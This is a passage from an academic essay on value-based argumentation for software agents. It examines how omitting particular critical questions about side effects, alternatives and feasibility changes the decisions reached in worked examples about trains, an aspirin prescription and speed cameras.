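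Either of two changes would close the gap. The formal CQ17 of 2007 applies whenever another agent's choice would change the resulting state, so it would raise a doubt here. *States, goals and values* instead uses a looser version of CQ9, under which a train should not move because moving *may* demote safety. Both questions were already on the list, and the gap arose because the program applied them too narrowly.

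### Whether the designer still settles the options

Atkinson and colleagues objected that with plan libraries and utility functions, the designer settles the options in advance. A fixed list of questions applied to a fixed model seems open to the same objection.

Wyner and colleagues make a similar criticism of programs that follow a list of rules. A program for noughts and crosses might have rules to complete a line if it can, otherwise block its opponent's line, and otherwise take the centre. One can object that the program has applied a rule wrongly, but not that the rule is bad. Yet they say of their own program that one "cannot, of course, question (or justify) the model itself". Atkinson and colleagues recognised the same limitation in 2016. They write that in the 2007 approach, people settle the form of the transition diagram before the program generates any arguments, so nobody can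 dispute it during the reasoning.

The two trains show how this can be a problem. If both rank safety above progress, each has a good argument for idling whenever both are waiting, so they may wait forever. *States, goals and values* mentions a signalling system and a social convention as possible solutions. But moving and idling are the only actions in the model, so asking about alternatives will never lead the trains to propose a signal.

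Still, the designer of a transition model decides less than the designer of a plan library, where someone has to approve each plan along with its side effects. The designer of a transition model describes what the actions do and which changes matter, and the program works out the arguments for and against each action in each state. Some of these arguments may surprise the designer, as the deadlock might. Users can also change the value ranking without rewriting the model.

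The 2016 version lets agents dispute more of the model. *States, goals and values* criticizes utility-based theories for often treating the utility function as given, whereas its own rules show why an agent thinks an action promotes a value. Atkinson and colleagues also propose a separate set of rules for causes, so that agents can argue about why an action would have a particular effect. Both are advantages over a single utility number. However, an agent can dispute a rule only if someone has written it, and no rule in Δ can concern a value outside V. *States, goals and values* leaves the justification of the values themselves to further machinery and says that "something must be taken as given".

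A more ambitious reply is that agents with different models can correct each other. The 2006 paper gives an example in which three agents, Jay, Kay and El, are choosing a treatment for a patient at risk of blood clots. Jay knows the patient's platelets are too sticky, Kay knows the patient has a history of gastritis, and El knows a drug to reduce stomach acid is available.

Kay assumes that the platelets are normal and proposes doing nothing, which is cheap. Jay corrects the assumption and recommends aspirin. Kay objects that aspirin could cause dangerous acidity in someone with gastritis. Jay suggests a different drug, but it is expensive. El answers Kay's objection by pointing out that an acid-reducing drug is available, and the group settles on aspirin whether it ranks safety or cost higher. None of the three had all the relevant facts at the start.

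The agents could do this because they differed only in their beliefs about the facts. They had the same value functions and a common vocabulary that already included gastritis and acidity. If the model had contained nothing about allergies, discussion could not have revealed that the patient was allergic to aspirin.

For the critique program, Wyner and colleagues explicitly assume that the two sides share the same propositions, agents, actions and values. The sides can still disagree about preconditions, results, value labels, the current state and the value ranking. One side can therefore correct the other's mistake about an action's result, but neither can point out a proposition that both models lack.

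One could drop the assumption, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon give an abstract example in which two agents have different vocabularies, one recognising three propositions and the other only two. By taking the third proposition into account, the agent with the richer model can show that an action demotes a value which the other agent expects it to promote, which is the kind of correction the reply needs.

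But the agent with the poorer model can object too, using CQ12 to CQ16 to claim that the other agent's states, actions or values don't exist because its own model lacks them. The questions show that the two models differ, but not which is better. They also give the second agent no way to add the missing proposition. The 2006 paper mostly avoids the difficulty by assuming that the participants have already agreed on meaning and context, though it accepts that such disputes can still arise with unfamiliar agents.

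The critique program also requires human users to express their arguments in terms of the model, so they cannot supply what both models lack. For example, someone who noticed a third train approaching the tunnel could not tell the program about it.

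## What an agent permits when no one asks about side effects

A harm can be missing from an agent's model, but an agent can also know about a harm and never bring it up. Jay, Kay and El, the software agents choosing a treatment for a patient at risk of blood clots, make a good test case. Each knows a fact the other two don't, and the example is small enough to work out what they would prescribe with and without a particular question.

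### The debate from start to finish

In the example from Atkinson and colleagues, the agents can give a patient aspirin, give clopidogrel, or do nothing. Both drugs reduce clotting by making the patient's platelets less sticky. The cost is small for doing nothing, medium for aspirin, and large for clopidogrel.

All three agents score the results the same way. On the value of cost, a small expense scores 1, a medium one 0 and a large one −1. On safety, reduced clotting scores 1 and dangerous stomach acidity scores −1. The acidity becomes dangerous if the patient has a history of gastritis and no acid-reducing drug is available.

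The table gives the arguments in order. The last column shows which of CQ1 to CQ17 each one answers.

| Argument | Agent | Value | Attacks | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, since the platelets are normal and it costs little | Kay | Cost | | |
| The platelets are too sticky | Jay | Truth | Doing nothing | CQ1 |
| Doing nothing would leave the clotting unreduced | Jay | Safety | Doing nothing | CQ9 |
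| Give aspirin, which reduces clotting | Jay | Safety | Doing nothing | CQ11 |
| With this patient's gastritis, aspirin would cause dangerous acidity | Kay | Safety | Aspirin | CQ8 |
| Give clopidogrel, which also reduces clotting | Jay | Safety | Aspirin | CQ5 |
| Aspirin is preferable to clopidogrel | El | Choice | Settles which drug wins if both are acceptable | |
| Clopidogrel is too expensive | All three | Cost | Clopidogrel | CQ9 |
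| An acid-reducing drug is available | El | Truth | The gastritis objection | CQ1 |

After the first four arguments, nothing attacks any of Jay's three, so the agents accept them and reject Kay's proposal. They would give aspirin whether they ranked safety or cost higher.

Kay then mentions the gastritis. Her objection and the argument for aspirin share the value of safety, so the objection defeats the argument under either ranking. The agents have already rejected doing nothing, so they have no acceptable option left.

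If the agents rank safety first, clopidogrel is an acceptable option. If they rank cost first, the objection to its price succeeds and they again have no acceptable option. El then reports that an acid-reducing drug is available. Because this is a matter of fact, it defeats the gastritis objection under either ranking, and aspirin becomes acceptable again. The other agents treat El as the authority on which drug to choose, so El's preference for aspirin settles the conflict with clopidogrel.

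The agents therefore choose aspirin under both rankings, but only because Kay doesn't try again. She could drop her mistaken assumption and propose doing nothing simply because it is cheap, since that option has no preconditions. Agents that ranked cost above safety would dismiss Jay's warning about clotting. They could also use CQ11 to object that giving aspirin rules out the cheaper course, and they would then do nothing.

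### Deleting both side-effect questions

If a designer removes CQ8 and CQ9 from the list, three arguments disappear: Jay's warning about unreduced clotting, the gastritis objection and the objection to clopidogrel's price. Jay's correction about the platelets still defeats the proposal to do nothing. El has no reason to mention the acid-reducing drug, because there is no gastritis objection to answer. The agents license aspirin under either ranking.

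Kay still knows that the patient has gastritis and what aspirin would do to such a patient, and she gives that result a score of −1. But the gastritis doesn't contradict Jay's premise that the platelets are too sticky, so she can't raise it under CQ1, and it isn't an alternative treatment either. None of the remaining questions leads her to use what she knows.

The full and shortened debates both end with aspirin, so comparing only the prescriptions wouldn't show what changes when the side-effect questions are deleted. In the full debate, the agents accept aspirin because an acid-reducing drug is available. Without the side-effect questions, they would accept aspirin even if the hospital had run out of that drug, and if the hospital did have it, they would have no reason to give it to the patient.

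Kay might be able to object without either question. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the practical reasoning scheme has a negative version, in which an agent should *not* perform an action because the result would demote a value. Kay's objection has this form, so a designer could let her raise it unprompted.

In the 2006 design, however, agents without a critical question generate only arguments in favour of actions. A designer could add a rule telling them to look for negative arguments too, but that rule would in effect be a side-effect question.

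### Harm to the same value and harm to another

CQ8 is for side effects that demote the value the action is meant to promote, and CQ9 is for side effects that demote a different value.

Atkinson and colleagues label the gastritis objection as the second kind, but by their own definitions it belongs to the first. The second kind requires two distinct values, a requirement they repeat shortly before the example, whereas Jay recommends aspirin for the sake of safety and the acidity also demotes safety. Their label does fit the other two side-effect objections. Kay wants to do nothing for the sake of cost, and Jay replies that this would demote safety. Jay proposes clopidogrel for the sake of safety, and the objection is that it would demote cost.

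The wrong label doesn't affect the outcome, because the evaluation depends on the values of the arguments, not on which question produced them. But it could mislead a designer choosing which questions to keep. Going by the labels, CQ8 plays no part in the debate, and a designer who deleted it for that reason would remove the gastritis objection.

The gastritis objection succeeds under every value ranking because it appeals to the same value as the argument it attacks, and no value can rank above itself. El can still answer it with a fact. The objection to clopidogrel's price succeeds if cost ranks above safety and fails if the ranking is reversed.

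This difference can depend on what the designer calls a value. In *Argumentation for Decision Support*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil retell the case with a single agent that consults several databases, though they stress that the medical content is only illustrative. In their version, the argument for aspirin promotes efficacy. The gastritis objection still concerns safety, which is now a different value, so an agent that ranks efficacy above safety can dismiss it. They consider such a case, in which the budget for clopidogrel is fixed and there may be no better option than to risk aspirin because a clot is judged the greater danger.

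If efficacy ranks first, the objection doesn't defeat the argument for aspirin, but the agent still accepts both, so a doctor who reads the accepted arguments will see the warning. With the side-effect questions deleted from the 2006 version, the agent never raises the objection, so the doctor gets no warning.

Neither choice of values lets an agent weigh the size of a benefit against the size of a harm. If the benefit and the harm both concern safety, the objection succeeds however small the harm is. An acidity score of −0.1 would defeat the argument for aspirin just as −1 does, because only the sign matters. If the benefit concerns efficacy and efficacy ranks first, the objection fails even when the side effect is fatal.

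Atkinson (2005) gives an example in *What Should We Do?* of agents trying to overcome this limit. In her reconstruction of the debate about invading Iraq, two agents argue that an invasion would bring democracy and so promote human rights. An opponent objects that an invasion would demote both human rights and respect for life.

The two agents answer the objection about respect for life by ranking human rights higher. They can't answer the objection about human rights this way, so they deny that causing casualties demotes human rights. Atkinson explains that they think the gains outweigh the losses. They are weighing a benefit against a harm, but the framework requires them to present this as a disagreement about whether there is any harm.

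Her thesis also suggests a way of adding up degrees of promotion, which she describes as rudimentary. Two benefits of sizes a and b combine to a + b − ab, so two moderate benefits of 0.5 each come to 0.75, which passes her threshold of 0.7 for acting. However, she doesn't use the formula to subtract a harm from a benefit to the same value.

### When a missing question blocks a good action

Leaving out CQ8 makes the agents too permissive, but leaving out CQ1 can make them too restrictive. The table shows what the agents permit with different lists of questions, based only on the arguments they make in the debate.

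| List of questions | If an acid-reducing drug is available | If none is available |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | Aspirin | Clopidogrel if safety ranks first; no option if cost does |
| Without CQ8 | Aspirin | Aspirin |
| Without CQ9 | Aspirin | Clopidogrel, whatever it costs |
| Without CQ8 and CQ9 | Aspirin | Aspirin |
| Without CQ1 | Clopidogrel if safety ranks first; doing nothing if cost does | The same |

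CQ1 matters here because agents can base objections on assumptions. The design lets an agent assume anything it doesn't believe to be false. Kay doesn't know whether an acid-reducing drug is available, and she assumes there isn't one. Without CQ1, El can't correct her, and her objection blocks aspirin even if the drug that would make it safe is available. Agents that rank safety first then choose clopidogrel, which costs more and, in this model, is no safer.

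The result is worse if the agents rank cost first. Removing CQ1 also removes Jay's correction about the platelets, so the agents accept Kay's proposal to do nothing, falsely believing that the platelets are normal. Jay can still warn that doing nothing would not reduce the clotting, but agents that rank cost first will dismiss this argument because it appeals to safety. With CQ1, Jay could have defeated Kay's false assumption under any ranking.

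A longer list can therefore lead to a worse decision. Suppose safety ranks first and an acid-reducing drug is available. Agents with neither CQ1 nor CQ8 choose aspirin, as they would with the full list. If the designer adds CQ8, the agents switch to the more expensive drug, and adding CQ1 as well makes them switch back. CQ8 is a good question, but without CQ1 the agents can't tell when its objections are mistaken.

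Leaving out a critical question can remove an attack that would have defeated a proposal, so the agent may permit that proposal. It can also remove an attack that would have defeated an objection, which then stands and may block a good action. In this debate, Jay uses CQ1 to attack a proposal, and El uses it to attack an objection.

The same omission can matter in one version of a case and not in another. In *Argumentation for Decision Support*, the argument for aspirin assumes that the patient has no condition that rules the drug out, and the agent finds the gastritis by checking this assumption. None of the paper's five questions is about harm to the same value, but the agent doesn't need such a question for this patient.

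If a designer deleted the question about assumptions from that list, the agent would probably miss the gastritis and permit aspirin. It could still find the problem if its question about harm to other values led it to consult the safety database, but in the example it uses that question only to check the price. Deleting the question about assumptions thus blocks aspirin in the 2006 version and permits it in the other. A designer couldn't predict from the list alone which mistake the agent would make.

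### Three reasons for the same silence

In Atkinson's thesis, an agent can raise CQ8 or CQ9 if and only if it can assume that the action would have some effect besides the intended one and if that effect scores negatively on one of the agent's values. An agent can therefore overlook a harm for three reasons.

| Cause | In the aspirin case | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| No question | Kay knows that aspirin is dangerous for this patient, but no question leads her to use this knowledge | Adding CQ8 |
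| No recorded effect | Kay asks CQ8 and knows about the gastritis, but nothing in her model links aspirin to acidity | Adding the link |
| No value that counts the effect | Kay asks CQ8 and expects the acidity, but none of her values gives it a negative score | Adding a score, or a new value |

In all three cases the graph of arguments looks the same, and the agents accept the argument for aspirin because nothing attacks it. Adding CQ8 helps only in the first case.

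The original example nearly has both of the other problems. Atkinson and colleagues list two results for aspirin, less sticky platelets and a medium expense. They don't list acidity, and the agents can object to it only because Atkinson and colleagues state separately when it becomes dangerous.

Jay's warning that doing nothing would harm safety has a similar weakness. The agents' safety scores cover reduced clotting and dangerous acidity but include no negative score for clotting that remains unreduced, so Jay can't make this objection if the definitions are taken literally. The gap doesn't affect the outcome, because his correction about the platelets defeats Kay's proposal anyway.

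An agent that knows little may still object. If it could assume any harm it had no reason to rule out, it could object that aspirin might cause acidity without knowing of any link between them. But it could make the same objection to doing nothing, so its objections would no longer help it choose. Atkinson and colleagues therefore suggest that a designer could require assumptions to be plausible. Kay might then still assume that no acid-reducing drug is available, but not that aspirin has a harmful effect nobody has recorded. The later rule that an unmentioned change is neutral also prevents the agent from objecting to unrecorded harms.

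Some cases don't fit neatly under one cause. Suppose an agent's model records that aspirin would lead to an ulcer a month later. Before Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended the scheme to later effects, agents considered only the state immediately after an action, so this agent would have missed the ulcer even when asking CQ8. A designer could fix this by making CQ8 cover later states, or by including the risk of an ulcer in the immediate result.

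Discussion among the agents can't make up for a missing score or question here, because all three use the same value scores and questions.

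## What an agent permits when no one asks about alternatives or feasibility

A plan with no hidden side effects can still be a poor choice, because another action might do as much good with fewer drawbacks, or the plan might not work. The aspirin example is a weak test of these failures because each treatment in it has only one result. A model of a debate about speed cameras is a better test because the result depends on how drivers respond.

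### Six outcomes of a road-safety policy

In the model Wyner and colleagues use for their critique program, too many people initially die on British roads, speeding is common and the government respects privacy. The government can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Motorists can slow down or carry on as before. A third "agent", Nature, represents whether accidents fall, which neither the government nor motorists control.

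The model has four values: life, compliance with the law, the government's budget, and freedom, which here means civil liberties such as privacy.

| Joint action | Government | Motorists | Accidents | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j0 | Does nothing | Carry on | No change | Nothing | Nothing |
| j1 | Installs cameras | Carry on | No change | Budget | Freedom |
| j2 | Installs cameras | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Freedom |
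| j3 | Installs cameras | Slow down | No change | Compliance | Freedom |
| j4 | Educates motorists | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
| j5 | Educates motorists | Carry on | Fall | Life | Budget |

In *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues build this model in stages from imagined responses to a public consultation and explain the less obvious labels. The government buys only as many cameras as it can afford, so cameras don't demote budget. If motorists ignore the cameras, fines bring in more than expected, which is why j1 promotes budget. Education costs more than the government has set aside and brings in no revenue. It saves lives even if motorists keep speeding, because they learn to control their cars better.

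### Cameras without a rival

Suppose an official proposes cameras to save lives and expects j2. The audience ranks life first, then freedom, then budget, and compliance last. For now, everyone accepts that motorists will slow down and that accidents will fall as a result.

CQ9, the question about harm to other values, raises the objection that cameras demote freedom. The audience ranks life above freedom, so the objection fails. If the designer has deleted CQ7, the question about other ways to promote the same value, the agent finds no further objection and permits the cameras.

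The agent correctly recognizes that the cameras demote freedom, and it accepts that loss. But j4 promotes life and compliance just as j2 does, and demotes budget instead of freedom. This audience would rather lose money than freedom, so the agent is giving up more than it needs to.

The other questions don't make up for the missing one. CQ11 concerns chances to promote some *other* value. Under its 2007 definition, a critic could use it to point out that education would improve compliance, but the audience ranks life above compliance and would dismiss that attack. Wyner and colleagues wouldn't raise it at all, because the cameras are expected to improve compliance too.

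An agent might also generate an argument for every action that promotes a value, as Atkinson and colleagues do, instead of waiting for a proposal. It would then have an argument for education even without CQ7. However, neither life-saving argument would attack the other, so the agent would accept both, even though the government can perform only one of the two actions in this model.

### What restoring the question changes

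With CQ7 back on the list, the argument for cameras and the argument for education attack each other. Both appeal to life, so both attacks succeed. The objection that education demotes budget fails because life ranks above budget. Value-based evaluation gives two preferred extensions, one containing the argument for cameras and the other the argument for education, so it rules out neither option.

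The same holds outside road safety. CQ7 finds only rivals that promote the same value, so a ranking of values can decide between them only indirectly, when some other objection defeats one of them. Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne's *A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation* keeps CQ7 and states that each audience will have a unique preferred extension, which can't be true in general if alternatives attack each other as they do here.

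Atkinson and colleagues notice the tie between cameras and education. They are "inclined" to choose education because an agent that chooses cameras must also accept an undefeated objection about freedom. But an agent that chooses education must likewise accept an undefeated objection about budget, so their reason is decisive only if extra money has removed that objection altogether.

A further rule could break the tie by favouring the option whose remaining objection concerns the less important value. For the audience in this example, that option is education. For an audience that ranks life first, budget second and freedom third, it would be cameras. The rule is sensible, but it isn't part of value-based evaluation, which tests each argument against its attackers and never compares all the gains and losses of one option with those of another.

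Nawab and colleagues add a different step for an agent that has accepted several actions. The agent orders them by whether each could prevent the others, opens up new opportunities or risks a bad side effect. This helps when the agent can eventually do all of them, but less when it must choose one option and reject the other.

Some rankings do settle the matter. Atkinson and colleagues treat the budget as a fixed limit and rank it first, followed by life and then freedom. The budget objection then defeats education, leaving cameras as the only option. If freedom ranks above life and the budget still comes first, the government does nothing.

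They also claim that ranking freedom first, budget second and life third would lead to education. By their own rules it wouldn't, because budget would outrank life and the budget objection would succeed. Education wins on the ranking alone only if freedom ranks above life and life ranks above budget.

Restoring CQ7 presents education as an option to whoever has to decide, even when it doesn't produce a decision. But the CQ7 test that Wyner and colleagues print for their program mistakenly requires the alternative to lead to the same next state as the proposal, and in this model no two government actions ever do. Taken literally, the test would miss even their own example, in which cameras are the alternative to a proposal for education. A designer who copied it would get the same results as if CQ7 were missing from the list.

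### Three questions, different rivals

As with the farewell trip to London, different rivals count under each of the three questions about alternatives. The table applies these questions, in their ordinary-language sense, to two proposals, both made for the sake of life. Wyner and colleagues mention the second proposal's goal as a possible definition of a civilised society.

| Proposal | Same consequences (CQ5) | Same goal (CQ6) | Same value (CQ7) |
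|---|---|---|---|
| Install cameras so that motorists obey speed limits | None | Education, if it makes motorists slow down | Education, even if they keep speeding |
| Educate motorists so that road deaths are acceptable and privacy is respected | None | None | Cameras, if motorists slow down and accidents fall |

CQ5 yields no alternatives because the consequences include everything true in the next state. Installing cameras leads to a state that includes intrusion on privacy, even though nobody installs them for that purpose, and education doesn't produce that intrusion. CQ6 leaves out such unwanted features but keeps the stated goal fixed. CQ7 also allows the goal to change, so it yields cameras as an alternative to education even though they fail to respect privacy.

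Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2007 formal definitions don't quite preserve these differences. Their CQ6 requires the alternative to reach the same state, so it is as narrow as CQ5 and yields no alternative to either proposal. Their CQ7 is too broad in one respect. It requires only a different joint action, so j5 counts as an alternative to j4 even though the government educates motorists in both. Wyner and colleagues correct this by requiring the proposer to do something different.

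By asking CQ5, CQ6 and CQ7, an agent can find only actions that are already in the model. Better street lighting might save lives without intruding on anyone's privacy, but the model doesn't include it. The agent also can't choose to install cameras *and* educate motorists, because the model allows the government only one action at a time. A member of the public could easily suggest either alternative. In *Using Argumentation to Structure E-Participation in Policy Making*, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Wyner describe a consultation tool that lets people type in such suggestions, but someone then has to add them to the model.

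Sometimes an action is absent because an analyst has already rejected it. Atkinson and colleagues consider a proposal for more traffic police, and suppose that the analyst dismisses it because the government couldn't recruit enough officers. The analyst makes this judgement about feasibility before the critical questions begin. If it is wrong, the agent can't discover the mistake by asking about alternatives.

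They also discuss abolishing speed limits, which would add a new transition to the model. Compliance would improve because there would be no limit to break. Someone who thought speed had little to do with accidents, and ranked compliance or freedom above life, would choose this option. An agent using the original model would never consider it, however it ranked these values.

### Four meanings of feasibility

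Walton's possibility question is whether the agent can do the action. The longer list separates this from three other doubts people might express by calling a plan "not feasible".

| Doubt | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action can't be done | CQ13 | The government has no power to install cameras |
| The circumstances are different | CQ1, CQ12 | Motorists already obey the speed limits |
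| The result isn't possible | CQ14, CQ15 | Deaths can't fall while motorists keep speeding |
| Others won't play their part | CQ17 | Motorists ignore the cameras |

If a designer deletes CQ13, the agent may permit an action it can't carry out, but it will usually find out when it tries. In this example, a government without the power to install cameras would waste some time and planning, but it wouldn't intrude on anyone's privacy.

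A mistake about the circumstances can be harmless or serious. Wyner and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that road deaths are already acceptable and proposes cameras to make motorists obey the law. The belief is false, but cameras would still promote compliance, so the mistake deserves only a warning. A mistake about speeding would be worse, because if motorists already obeyed the limits, cameras would take away some of their freedom without improving compliance.

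Questions about whether a result is possible can also do harm. In the first version of the speed-camera model, fewer people die whenever motorists obey the limits, so there is no state in which motorists obey them and too many people still die. An agent with this model could use CQ14 to dismiss a critic who feared that outcome, because the model makes it impossible. Atkinson and colleagues add the state, along with Nature, only when they consider responses from people who doubt that speeding is an important cause of deaths.

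Deleting CQ14 would have stopped the agent from dismissing the critic in this way, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing state.

### When motorists ignore the cameras

CQ17 has the largest effect in this example. Without it, the agent accepts the cameras because of what happens in j2, and never considers j1 or j3. If motorists ignore the cameras, the result is j1, in which the government has reduced freedom, saved no lives and gained only income from fines. If motorists slow down but accidents don't fall, the result is j3, in which more people obey the law but no fewer die.

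An audience that ranks freedom above budget and compliance would reject cameras if it expected either of these results, so only one of the three camera outcomes is acceptable to it. It would accept education whether or not motorists slowed down, because education promotes life in both of its outcomes, j4 and j5, and the audience ranks life above budget, the value that education demotes.

Restoring CQ17 raises two objections to the argument for cameras, that motorists may not slow down and that slower driving may not reduce deaths. These are doubts about facts, so an agent cannot use a value ranking to dismiss them. If nobody can answer them, they defeat the argument for cameras and leave education as the only way to save lives. So CQ17 can break the tie that remained after CQ7.

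If someone answers both doubts, the tie returns. Atkinson and colleagues suggest answering them with pilot studies, accident statistics and the experience of other countries, which they note lie outside the model. In *States, goals and values*, one train instead defends its plan to move by showing that the other train has no argument for moving. The government could similarly argue that motorists will slow down to avoid fines, but whether fines are enough to deter them is one of the points in dispute.

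This kind of answer depends on knowing what other people want. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon propose a method that uses only the reasoning agent's own beliefs and preferences. The government would then rely on its own beliefs about what motorists will do, without working out how motorists rank their values.

A list without CQ17 can still cover the doubt behind it. Nawab and colleagues use only six questions: CQ1, CQ2, CQ7, CQ8, CQ9 and CQ11. In their example, a head of department considers asking a student to write a conference paper, and the student may not manage it. Nawab and colleagues raise this doubt under CQ2, the question of whether the action has the stated consequences, by reading it more loosely than its formal version. The formal CQ2 covers only the case where the student succeeds, so a program that followed it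 would miss the doubt.

The wider, 2007 version of CQ17 raises a doubt about education as well as cameras, because j4 and j5 lead to different states. Wyner and colleagues' narrower version raises no doubt about education as a way to save lives, because both outcomes promote life. The narrower version could fail to flag a train crash, but it gives the more useful result here.

Education looks safe partly because the model leaves out the cases in which it fails. With three government actions and two each for motorists and Nature, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations, and the model includes only six. In two of the missing six, the government educates motorists and accidents don't fall. Atkinson and colleagues exclude these two by assuming that education *always* reduces deaths.

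If a designer added either of these outcomes, a critic could use CQ17 against education too, because the government might spend more than its budget and save no lives. Asking CQ17 can't reveal this possibility if the designer leaves the outcome out. The agent's preference for education when the doubts about cameras go unanswered therefore depends on the assumption that the outcome can't happen.

### Comparing the three omissions

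The three omissions lead to different kinds of bad decision. The table compares them in the speed camera example, where CQ9 is the missing question about side effects.

| Missing question | What can go wrong | When people may notice | What they can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (CQ9) | An unnoticed harm: cameras reduce freedom and nobody has weighed the loss | When those affected complain or someone looks for harm | The privacy already lost |
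| Alternatives (CQ7) | A needlessly costly choice: cameras save lives, but education would have spared freedom | Perhaps never, because the cameras work | The freedom lost before a switch to education |
| Others' cooperation (CQ17) | A cost without the benefit: motorists ignore the cameras | When speeds or deaths fail to fall | The privacy lost, and lives that education might have saved |

Omitting only CQ7 has a limited effect on the quality of the decision. The agent has still checked for the cameras' side effects and judged the cameras worthwhile despite them under its own ranking, so it gets an acceptable result, though not the best one available. The difference between the two results could still be large, because the model doesn't record how many lives either policy saves.

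There is no similar limit if CQ9 is missing, because the unnoticed harm might concern the value that the audience ranks highest. For example, an audience that put freedom first would reject cameras if it considered their side effects, but would permit them if it didn't.

An error in the model can have the same effect. In one formal definition, Bench-Capon and colleagues reverse the signs for freedom, so that a new intrusion on privacy counts as promoting freedom. Their transition table has the correct sign, but a program built from the definition would detect no harm to freedom when it applied CQ9, and could even generate an argument for cameras on the grounds that they promote freedom.

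If CQ17 is missing, people know the cost in advance and are mistaken only about the benefit, so they know what to check. They could tell fairly soon whether motorists were ignoring the cameras by measuring their speeds, although it would probably take longer to tell whether slower driving had reduced deaths.

Noticing the failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an agent that ranks budget first would install cameras to collect the fines, even if it expected motorists to keep speeding. If deaths then failed to fall, it would have no reason to remove the cameras, although an agent that ranks freedom above budget would.

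A choice with needless drawbacks is the hardest of the three to notice from its results. With the cameras, deaths fall, motorists obey the law and the loss of freedom is no greater than expected. To discover that education would have been better, someone has to compare the cameras with a policy the government never tried. Asking CQ7 would have prompted this comparison before the decision.

To undo any of these decisions, the government would need a second step, such as taking the cameras down. CQ1 to CQ17 cover only the first step, a limit that Atkinson and Bench-Capon later removed with their look-ahead schemes. The final speed-camera model has a rule that ending an intrusion on privacy promotes freedom, but its published transitions cover only the government's first move. In the first version of the model, the government can't stop operating the cameras once they have made motorists slow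 down, even if it later learns that education was better.

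## Ways to handle questions missing from the list

In the aspirin and speed-camera examples, repairing the agent's list is easy because we know which question the designer deleted. But a designer who has overlooked a question doesn't know what to add. Experts or a language model may be able to suggest the missing question. If they can't, the designer can try to limit the damage with rules about who has to prove what, when questioning may stop and what the agent does in the meantime.

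### Who has to prove what

In 1996 Walton thought that a critic could ask a critical question without having to support it, and that asking one shifted the burden of proof to the person who made the argument. Walton and Godden report that this view became harder to defend when researchers tried to draw the questions in argument diagrams. In 2004 Henry Prakken, Chris Reed and Walton proposed that who bears the burden depends on the question.

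Some questions challenge an assumption that the argument relies on without stating. The critic can ask them without evidence, and the proponent has to defend the assumption. Other questions point to an exception, a circumstance in which the argument fails, and the critic has to show that it applies. For example, someone who relies on an expert may have to show that the expert looked at the evidence, but a critic who suggests that the expert is lying needs some grounds for saying so.

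Carneades, a model of legal argument also implemented as software, uses the same division. An assumption counts as true until someone questions it, and then it needs support. An exception has no effect until someone supports it.

Walton and Godden applied this test to Walton's five questions from 1990. Each question corresponds to a stated premise, so the test implies that a critic never has to support any of them. But Walton and Godden found that a critic can pose each question either weakly, as a probe, or strongly, as an objection, and only the objection needs support. A critic who asks "Isn't aspirin dangerous for this patient?" should therefore be ready to mention the patient's gastritis.

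Godden and Walton note that even a weak question can defeat an argument, because it may make the proponent realise she has overlooked something. A doctor who proposes aspirin might remember the patient's gastritis when someone asks about side effects. If the question isn't on the list, she loses this reminder.

Questions about alternatives are hard to classify. Bart Verheij's legal diagrams give critical questions four roles: criticising a premise, pointing to an exception, setting a condition for using the scheme, and pointing to other arguments about the conclusion. Education as an alternative to speed cameras seems to belong to the last group, because it is the basis of a rival argument. It doesn't show that the argument for cameras rests on a false assumption, or that cameras are an exceptional case in which saving lives is no reason to act.

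### Why a missing question puts a burden on no one

Suppose a doctor proposes a drug for a patient with a rare condition, and there is no evidence about whether the drug is safe for people with that condition. The table shows what happens under each way of handling the question about side effects.

| Treatment of the question | If nobody raises it | If someone raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: the drug is safe for her | The drug is acceptable | The drug is unacceptable until the doctor has evidence of safety |
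| Exception: the drug would harm her | The drug is acceptable | The drug stays acceptable until the critic has evidence of harm |
| Not on the list | The drug is acceptable | A person can still object, but a program that relies on the list never raises it |

A burden of proof settles what to conclude when evidence is lacking, but it applies only to questions that someone has raised. If a question about a drug's safety is missing from the list and no one raises it, neither the doctor nor the critic has to prove anything on that point, so both can follow the rules and still accept a dangerous drug.

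One could also impose a duty to ask critical questions. Walton argued in 2003 that some kinds of dialogue may require this of participants. Godden and Walton add that if the rules oblige people to accept a conclusion reached by proper argument, anyone unwilling to accept it is under considerable pressure to object. Such a duty can draw out objections that critics would otherwise keep to themselves, but not objections they haven't thought of. Nor does it help with a program, which already goes through every question it has.

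When Walton revised his scheme in 2007, he proposed evaluating plans with diagrams in which each critical question appears as either an assumption or an exception. He concluded that this works only if every question can be classified as one or the other, and that it fails when people cannot resolve a dispute about who bears the burden of proof.

The untested drug could easily lead to such a dispute. One doctor might say that anyone who proposes a drug must show that it is safe. Another might reply that the illness is certain to harm the patient, so anyone who wants to withhold treatment must show that the drug would be worse. Since there is no evidence either way, the decision depends entirely on how they classify the question, and they can't settle that by looking at the drug. They would have this problem even with a complete list of questions.

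### Closing the discussion and reopening it

Walton and Godden suggest keeping an argument open to questions until the dialogue closes. This gives people more time to think of a missing question but doesn't help them find it. The longer the discussion continues, the more harm the delay may do.

A rule for reopening the discussion may be more useful. Walton and Godden mention that how much people should question something before accepting it depends partly on whether they can retract their acceptance later. A government that can take down its speed cameras has less need to think of every objection in advance than a doctor who is about to give an injection. If someone raises the question of privacy after a month, the government can reconsider, although it can't give back the privacy people have lost by then.

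To reconsider a plan, people need to know why they accepted it. *TRACE*, the proposal for auditing software agents, requires an agent to keep a record of the claims, evidence and objections behind each plan. Nobody may overwrite a record, and corrections are added as new revisions linked to the old version. If someone later discovers a harm, an auditor can check whether anyone had considered it. The designer can then learn from the record which question to add before the agent repeats the mistake, though the record doesn't prevent the first one.

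### Adding a catch-all question

A designer could end the list with "Is there any other reason not to do this?" This covers every objection but, like the general lists of questions, doesn't suggest any particular one. It also works badly whether it is treated as an assumption or as an exception.

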